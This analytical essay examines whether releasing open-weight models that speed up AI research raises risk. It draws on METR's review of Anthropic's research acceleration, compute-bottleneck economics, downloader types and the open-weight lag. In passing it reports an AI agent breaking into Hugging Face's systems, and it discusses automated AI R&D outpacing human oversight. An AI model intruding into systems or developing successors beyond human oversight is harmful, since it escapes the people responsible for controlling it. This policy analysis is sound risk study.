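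Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, strongly influence the result. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a model) had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that nobody outside can test.

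The AECI consists of tasks with answers that are easy to verify, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Models could improve twice as fast at these without doing so at work with vague goals. METR says it may also be overestimating the acceleration because Anthropic's research may have benefited from things other than AI, and because its progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look high. The acceleration could also be greater than estimated, since some growth rates have risen further in recent months and gains on the index have at times understated gains in real-world effects.

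METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. New ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so some other input would have to increase remarkably. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. The evidence is somewhat more credible because it changed the minds of people who had predicted otherwise.

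### How much of it is due to AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of the company's work. Training compute was already growing during the earlier period, and steady growth would have produced steady improvement, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than before.

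METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.7, and everything else alone would have raised it to about 1.2. Across METR's wider range, AI alone would have raised the rate to between 1.2 and 2.6.

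Ruling out training compute does not establish that AI was the cause. Thomas points out that research methods, data and the way a company organises its work can all change in the same year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having caused a doubling, but they could not rule out other causes.

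Dean Ball accepts that AI is helping, but he notes that METR's statement about training compute leaves out inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. Writing code, designing experiments, producing artificial training data and analysing results all use it. In Hyperdimensional, he writes that every leading laboratory has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. If a company runs ten times as many copies of the same agent, AI will do more of its research even though the agent is no better.

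Ball's point does little to weaken the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, because extra agents are still AI doing research and METR had data on Anthropic's spending on them. But it suggests that part of the acceleration came from using more chips rather than from better models. That matters for open release because people who download a model have to pay for their own chips.

Ball also mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were both sceptical of METR's results. Like Ball, they spoke only for themselves. According to Ball, some sceptics complained of a lack of empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and others observed that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing power that is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

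The complaint about spending needs more evidence. Index points and dollars have no common unit, so it means little to say that one is growing faster than the other. A more relevant test would compare how fast spending grew before and after October 2025. Faster growth in spending might explain the acceleration, but METR's finding rules this out for at least training compute.

The sceptics are right about the rigour of the published version. It supports the claim that scores rose faster much better than it supports any particular estimate of how much AI contributed. thezvi replies that METR is presenting only the evidence it may publish, and implies that the unpublished case is stronger. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The full text might strengthen the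 case for a large AI contribution without showing how large it was.

### The staff's own estimates

The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October came from informal Slack polls. People answered without much thought, which is another reason METR gave the polls little weight. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported a gain about half as large. The increase may mean the newer model helped more, even if both numbers are too high.

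The wording of such questions makes a big difference. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger.

Redwood Research called even the fourfold gain that staff reported with an earlier model very unlikely. Its guess that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times faster provides a rough check on METR's result. If AI alone made Anthropic's rate of improvement about 1.7 times as high, the uplift would be a little under four. If Redwood's guess is extended with a simple power law, a 12-fold uplift would make progress about 2.7 times faster. This is slightly above the highest AI contribution implied by METR's range, so the polls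 are hard to reconcile with METR's findings but not far from them. These estimates all depend on one guess about how uplift affects progress, which could easily be wrong.

An uplift anywhere near four would satisfy premise 1 for Anthropic's own researchers.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

METR found no evidence that limits on new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data would be a significant obstacle to further improvement in Anthropic's models over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual limits, so outside readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked or how close any limit came to being a problem.

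Even if AI progress continues for a year without obstacles, it may still depend on a growing supply of chips and money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, addresses whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without that growth. The paper diagrams AI progress as loops of cause and effect. In a simple loop, a better model makes researchers more productive, they find better algorithms, and those algorithms produce a better model.

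Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which the effect rises when the cause rises by 1%. The strength of the loop depends on the product of the elasticities. If the three links have elasticities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, the product is 0.6, so a 1% improvement in the model leads to a further improvement of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the improvements keep shrinking. If the first elasticity rose to 1, the product would be 1.2, and each round would add more than the last.

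Because the elasticities multiply, a single low one can hold back the whole loop. A shortage of chips for experiments, for example, could make extra research labour nearly useless. METR's tentative finding about obstacles may therefore matter more for the future than its estimate of 1.9.

Before METR's assessment appeared, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loops were still too weak to sustain themselves. METR's result doesn't refute this, because a laboratory could double its rate of improvement while the product of the elasticities was still below 1, particularly if it was also running many more agents. Finding out whether the loops now sustain themselves would require knowing how fast Anthropic's models would have improved with a fixed supply of chips. The paper lists figures that AI companies could measure and feasibly publish to help answer such questions.

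The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones, since AI systems might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. If Anthropic's acceleration is narrow in this way, the AECI overstates how fast its models are becoming useful or dangerous in other fields. Narrow progress might still be enough to meet an AI-research threshold, provided it extends from benchmarks to real research.

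Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. These projections assume that the remaining research tasks will be about as easy to automate as those AI has already taken over. KSL reports METR's finding that AI still needs people's help to contribute much to the central parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of significant "signs of life", so that could change soon, but a year of data is too little to predict when.

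### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that include its view of how far AI has automated its research. METR has reviewed two of them and each time found fault with the evidence or the account that Anthropic presented.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

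Much of METR's criticism concerned Anthropic's staff survey, which it said asked too few people, offered answers that were too coarse, framed the questions badly, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

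Anthropic's August report acknowledged more acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. Redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

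There were already reasons to suspect the August estimate was low. In July, Kwa (2026) had estimated the research uplift from coding agents alone at more than two. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Source | Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October | Personal productivity with AI | About 12 times |
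| Kwa, July | Research uplift from coding agents alone | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Speed of research compared with having no AI | Less than 2 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Growth of the AECI compared with before October 2025 | 1.7 times |
| METR's calculation, November | The same, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

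The AECI figures measure research progress, whatever its cause, while the first three rows measure how much AI helps researchers. If AI causes most of the acceleration, the uplift is probably larger than the acceleration, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic's August claim that research was less than twice as fast is therefore hard to reconcile with a near-doubling of progress due mostly to AI, unless much changed between August and October.

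### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it may imminently meet its own threshold, a few days before METR published its assessment. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the statement concerned future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always noticed significant accelerations immediately and might miss one again.

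Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, disagreed with Anthropic about the timing. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

Whether the acceleration meets Anthropic's threshold depends on how it is measured. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. If the current threshold is similar, an acceleration of 1.9 almost meets it, but the part attributable to AI, about 1.7, falls further short. However, progress in 2024 and 2025 was probably faster than the average since 2018, partly because of reasoning models, so METR was comparing the past year with a period that was already fast. The acceleration would be greater if measured against the older average. Version 2.2 also measured progress in effective compute, which does not convert neatly into points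 on the AECI. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that the threshold may or may not have been met.

A threshold that is supposed to trigger action has a serious defect if a developer has to act only once it is sure the threshold has been reached. The developer could act many months late, while its models are improving unusually fast. Anthropic warned investors that AI could speed up model development faster than the company can develop and test safety measures. Requiring action when the upper end of a plausible range reaches the threshold would avoid the delay but cause some false alarms. That seems the better rule for open release, where a mistake is permanent.

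On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, promised a report within weeks on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands relative to its policy, along with new safety and security measures. At that point, Anthropic had not declared that it had crossed the threshold. According to UA.News, the company does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and is considering changing its policy to keep people in control.

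METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI also publishes measures of how much AI speeds up its research, which Ball considers good evidence that AI has become an important input there too. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but that target is little evidence of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving now. Without outside access to other developers like METR's to Anthropic, there is no good way to tell whether Anthropic is unusual.

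### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, he justified them by saying that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

The commercial reason alone would explain the redactions, particularly just before a share offering, so they are not strong evidence that the details are dangerous. Critics quoted by The Indian Express also see a contradiction in a company warning about the dangers of rapid AI development while accelerating its own. The second reason is still plausible, because a competitor that learned which research tasks Anthropic had handed to AI, and which methods had worked, could skip much of the trial and error.

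If McCandlish is right, some of the ability to speed up AI research comes from knowledge that may not be in a model's weights. Someone who downloaded a model as good as Anthropic's might then get much less from it than Anthropic does, which weakens premise 2. But this knowledge can also spread through published papers or employees who change jobs, and an AI-research threshold that applied only to weights would do nothing to stop that.

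Secrecy also makes it harder for governments to set a sensible threshold, because they need to know how much AI is speeding up research and why. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let at least some outsiders check METR's conclusions without giving competitors the roadmap, as long as nobody leaked it.

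## Whether the weights are enough without computing power and know-how

Besides a good model, Anthropic's researchers have chips to test ideas on, working training code, data, and a long record of what has failed. Premise 2, that whoever downloads the weights gets the research speed-up, is true only of people who have enough of these things or can get them.

### What research needs besides a model

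The biggest expense is probably computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs that produced its public models, and the rest went into experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of fully open models, give similar ratios. Laboratories experiment so much because they often can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it on a large model.

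Research agents also need chips to run on. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think companies probably still spend little on running such models compared with experiments and staff.

An open-weight release usually lacks the training data, the training code and any record of failed experiments, and that record may be more useful than the code. If 90% of the compute goes into finding out what works, a rival who already knew could in principle build the same model with a tenth of the compute. If so, it makes sense that Anthropic feared handing out a "roadmap", which was one of its reasons for redacting METR's assessment.

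Some of this knowledge spreads anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese developers with strong reasons to copy, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so what they learn from others evidently doesn't spare them most of the work.

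A capable model can make up for part of what a downloader lacks by writing training code, searching the literature and generating practice data. It cannot supply chips, so a lack of computing power is the hardest to make up for.

### The compute argument, with numbers

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms argues that laboratories behind the frontier lack the compute to run a self-improvement loop with open-weight models. Compute might matter this much because ideas have to be tested. If a model let ten researchers do the thinking and programming of a hundred, they would have ten times as many ideas but the same chips to test them on, so most of the ideas would have to wait.

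How much the extra labour helps then depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes two possibilities. Researchers with more time might choose experiments more carefully, or learn what they need from smaller ones. Alternatively, every good idea might eventually need a test that uses a lot of computing power, in which case extra labour would soon stop helping.

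Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Here the inputs are research labour and compute, and the output is the pace of research. All three are fractions of what a leading laboratory has. The elasticity of substitution determines how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula is:

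pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose a group has a tenth of the laboratory's research labour and a hundredth of its compute. If a released model multiplies the group's labour by ten, the group will have as much labour as the laboratory but still only a hundredth of the compute.

If the elasticity is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), the formula reduces to the square root of the product of compute and labour. Before the release, the group's pace was √(0.01 × 0.1), or about 3% of the laboratory's. With the model, its pace is √(0.01 × 1), or 10%, so the release has roughly tripled it.

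If the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes 2 / (1/compute + 1/labour). The model raises the group's pace from 2 / (100 + 10), or about 1.8%, to 2 / (100 + 1), or about 2.0%. Even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2%, so the group was already close to the limit set by its chips before it had the model.

These figures leave out the chips needed to run the agents. If the group gives the agents half of its chips, its pace at an elasticity of 1 rises to only 7%. At an elasticity of 0.5 it falls to 1%, lower than before the release, because the agents use chips that the experiments needed. A sensible group would run fewer agents, so its labour would increase less than tenfold.

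The comparison also assumes that the laboratory's own labour does not grow. If it grows tenfold too, the group's relative pace stays at about 3% in the Cobb-Douglas case and falls to about 1% at an elasticity of 0.5. Premise 2 does not require anyone to catch up, though, since a group that triples its pace has gained a great deal even if the leader pulls further ahead.

### Estimates of the elasticity

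Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and they measured how the companies' mix of compute and researchers changed in response.

Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, if the relative price of compute halved, a company would buy about six times as much of it per employee, so labour and compute would be easy to substitute for each other.

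Their second calculation counted experiments near the scale of the latest models instead of raw compute. Models had grown so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. By this measure, they could not replace large experiments with labour, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs labour and large experiments in fixed proportions.

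Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two estimates. Even with the larger of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report, the first would be at least about 1.3 and the second at most about 0.7. The first calculation assumes that researchers need compute in general, while the second assumes that they need experiments on models close in size to the best ones.

The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute for experiments implies that it used nine times as much on experiments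 as on training, although the two figures may define research differently. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job adverts and salary websites.

The first calculation has the better data. But allowing for the size of the companies' training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first calculation were correctly specified. The second is probably the better guide for someone trying to match the frontier, though the first may be closer for someone improving small models, whose experiments need little computing power.

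Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In a July 2026 note, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complementary, but it deals with AI replacing human labour and leaves compute for experiments to future research.

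Other industries offer a rough guide. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI post that cites economists' estimates for manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. The figure for AI research could well be higher, because a factory worker can do little without a machine, while a researcher can at least think about which experiment to run.

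The result depends on the weight given to each input as well as on the elasticity. According to a summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compute may deserve about two-thirds of the weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula. If a company spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the cost, so this roughly fits another figure in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. With these weights, the released model would raise the example group's pace from about 2.2% to 4.6%, so a tenfold gain in labour would only about double it.

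The table gives the group's pace for each elasticity, with equal weights. It also shows what ten times as much compute would do.

| Elasticity | Before the release | Ten times the labour | Ten times the compute instead | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, roughly) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 2.4% | 3.7% | 10% | 24% |
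| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2% | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 4.6% | 35% | 10% | 46% |

At the lower elasticities, the group would gain much more from extra chips than from the model. If the group got the chips, the model would be worth having in every case except the first.

### The cost of running a large open model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so just holding the model would take 35 chips, or 18 at half a byte per parameter. A working agent needs more memory to keep track of its task, which helps explain why Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators.

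In PostTrainBench, ten hours on one H100 cost at most about $30, which suggests a price of about $3 an hour. At that rate, 64 chips would cost about $190 an hour, $4,600 a day or $1.7 million a year. The actual cost could be higher, since Moonshot AI may have had newer and more expensive chips in mind. But a system of that size can run many agents at once, which lowers the cost per agent.

Many users would not need such a system, because hosting companies run open-weight models and charge by the amount of text the models process. A small team can therefore use Kimi K3 without owning a chip. The team then depends on a company that could in principle monitor it, but the team can choose among many such companies, and the original developer controls none of them.

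Retraining the model costs more than running it. By a common rule of thumb, ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it must store the planned change to each weight and averages of earlier changes. For Kimi K3, this comes to about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s at about $40,000 a day. Cheaper methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. They need little more memory than running the model, but they may limit how much it can learn.

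### Ways around a shortage of chips

The most general answer to the compute argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so if it triples, reaching that level takes a third of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast this efficiency grows, and the last column of the table is calculated from those rates.

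| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Time until the same model takes a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 11 years |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| Pre-training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 4 years |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 4 years |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2 years |

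On these figures, a group with a hundredth of a laboratory's training compute could match one of the laboratory's present models in two to eleven years, provided the group learned of the new methods. The laboratory would have better models by then, because it also benefits from better algorithms and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Epoch AI argues that using compute more efficiently closes the gap between developers only if it helps those with little compute more than those with a lot. The estimates for small and frontier models suggest that efficiency has grown faster at large scale, which favors developers with more compute. Some inventions, including the transformer (the design behind current language models), save more compute the more of it a developer uses. Having few chips may push a laboratory to try riskier ideas, but most major innovations have come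 from companies with many chips.

If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, a group that falls behind the leader would still pose that danger once it reached that level, even if it got there three years later.

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method loosely called distillation. Of the ways to save compute, this one most favours those with few chips. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it reduces the compute needed to approach the frontier by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model. Smaller copies perform worse. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of hard science questions, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

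Open release makes distillation easier because nobody can cut off access to the teacher model, whereas a company with a closed model can ban accounts or keep its best model for selected customers. But distillation mostly transfers abilities that the teacher already has. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 could use it to make a smaller model that costs less to run, and so run more agents on the same chips. They would need other methods to build a model stronger than Kimi K3.

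Post-training is the most direct reply to danielms, because part of the laboratory's advantage in compute comes with the weights. But Epoch AI, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that teaching a model to reason across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which means building many practice environments and running the model in them repeatedly. This is much more expensive than fine-tuning on good examples.

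AI agents might also waste less compute than people do. IFP describes an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time of five to seven days. If agents can also get more out of each hour of chip time, the example group would need fewer chips than the formula gives. One project in one field is weak evidence, particularly since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising ideas too soon.

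Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that a fixed supply of chips and long training runs would slow progress, but that plausible workarounds exist, so the first fully automated laboratory might produce dramatically better systems within months. That scenario assumes a leading laboratory's chips. The same workarounds might not be enough for a group with a hundredth as many.

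Public experiments on little hardware have had modest results. The NanoGPT speedrun now attracts enough automated work that METR published a note in April 2026 classifying the contributions of people and agents. The PostTrainBench runs and Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuned GLM-5.3 show that cheap automated research is possible, but no agent in either case produced a model stronger than itself.

Anyone with enough money can rent chips. If a leading laboratory had a million of them, a hundredth would be 10,000, which would cost about $260 million a year at $3 an hour each. A tenth would cost $2.6 billion. Even the group in the worked example is therefore quite rich, and only large companies and governments could afford the tenfold increase in compute that would help it most. Orders of that size are also hard to hide from the companies that rent out the chips.

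### Four kinds of downloader

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that developers who test open models often don't make clear whom they are worried about. Zhang proposes describing possible wrongdoers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The scheme is for weapons and cyberattacks, but the same attributes matter in AI research, where infrastructure and money probably matter more.

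A hobbyist has little computing power or know-how. Krikorian (2026) points out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that many of the two million open models on Hugging Face run on a laptop, but models the size of Kimi K3 don't. With $10,000, a hobbyist could rent 64 chips for about two days, or one chip for more than four months. That is enough to pay for an agent that makes a small model better at a particular task, which could matter if the task were harmful, but it is nowhere near enough to build a model stronger than the one downloaded.

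A university group with $1 million a year for compute could rent about 38 H100s full time. It has the expertise to direct an agent well and could do much more research on small models than before. It would affect frontier models mainly through its ideas. If the group published a better training method, a company with more chips could scale it up and benefit from the speed-up.

Second-rank companies are better placed to use released weights. Epoch AI's analysis covers laboratories with roughly a tenth of the frontier's compute, a description that fits several Chinese developers and many publishers of open models. These companies already have working training code, data and experienced staff, and their main difficulty is money. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, according to Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who favours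 openness.

States vary more than other actors in what they lack. Some have excellent researchers but too few chips, partly because of export controls. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap in compute much within two or three years, although its companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Other states could buy many chips but would struggle to recruit people who know how to use them for research.

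The next table applies the formula from the worked example to three of these actors, again with a model that multiplies research labour by ten. The shares of labour and compute are illustrative. The university's compute is 38 chips out of a million.

| Actor | Share of the laboratory's labour | Share of its compute | Pace before and after, elasticity 1 | Pace before and after, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
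| University group | 1% | 0.004% | 0.06% to 0.2% | 0.008%, almost unchanged |
| Second-rank company | 10% | 10% | 10% to 32% | 10% to 18% |
| State with chips but few researchers | 1% | 10% | 3.2% to 10% | 1.8% to 10% |

The state's result is the most worrying. A state with idle chips and few researchers would gain a great deal from a model that supplies research labour if compute is a poor substitute for labour. That should be the case if labour is a poor substitute for compute, as people who doubt that downloaders could speed up their research usually argue. At an elasticity of 0.5, this state's pace rises more than fivefold, compared with about threefold at an elasticity of 1. The gain requires a model that can choose and run experiments largely by itself, because an assistant that only multiplies its users' skill would do much less for a country with hardly any skilled users.

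The second-rank company gains at either elasticity because its chips and staff are in balance, but it might still fall further behind. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

Premise 2 is therefore false for hobbyists and mostly false for universities, except in research on small models. It is probably true for second-rank companies and for states that have or can rent large numbers of chips, if the released model can multiply their research labour several times. A developer that publishes weights cannot choose who downloads them, so a test of research ability before release should assume a downloader with tens of thousands of chips.

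## What open release adds to what actors could already get

Premise 3 is that people who download a model could not soon have got the same research help another way. It does not hold for a university group that downloads Kimi K3 for its research if the group was already paying for a closed model that helps as much. The download mostly saves that group money.

### Marginal risk

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with the idea of judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with substitutes. This is a sensible standard for a single release decision, because withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not have done without it.

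The usual objection, which Tse and colleagues also raise, is that small additions accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If each new open model is 10% more useful for AI research than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully claim that its own release adds little, but after seven releases open models are nearly twice as useful as at the start (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

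A regulator could instead compare every model with what was available on a fixed date. This would measure the total effect of all releases since then, which a government needs to know when writing a rule for all developers, since an early enough rule could have prevented all seven releases. But it would also hold the seventh developer responsible for six earlier releases, which that developer cannot undo by withholding its own model. A developer deciding about one model needs to know how much that release would add.

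### Other routes to the same help

The easiest substitute for open weights is paid access to a closed model. On PostTrainBench, the closed models on sale are about as good at research as the best open ones. But a customer can't retrain a closed model freely, and the company can refuse requests. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. According to Commey, the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Refusals are less likely for ordinary training code, though Anthropic has limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI research.

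Open models can also be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared costs on tasks that two models always solved. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model, GLM-5.2, cost $6.12. If the cost ratio is similar for research tasks, a fixed budget would pay for about two and a half times as many with the open model.

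Distillation lets a company pay for access to a stronger model and train its own model on the outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way, about 25 times as many as it took to distil DeepSeek's R1.

Distilled models may still fall short on the hardest work. UK AISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), conducted jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in a web browser's software. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. If this speculation is right, a distilled model is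 a poor substitute for one that can do the difficult parts of research.

Theft gives an actor the weights themselves, perhaps of a model that nobody outside the company has used. Few groups could steal them, and those that could, such as state agencies, probably have the chips to run the model. Publishing the same model later would add nothing for those groups, though it could add a great deal for everyone else.

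A company with enough chips and staff can also develop an equally good model itself. Everyone else who wants downloadable weights has to wait for another developer to publish some.

### The open-weight lag

The length of that wait depends on the open-weight lag, which is how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates from three to seven months, depending on the date and the ability. Most government estimates are a little longer, including those in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

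| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months on average |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
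| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, which is what a lag usually means, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. How long open models will take to reach today's best closed model is a forecast, and it can be quite different. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4. The best scores rise by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so at that pace open models would need six to seven months to close the gap.

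The lag also varies widely between abilities. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI reported that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models.

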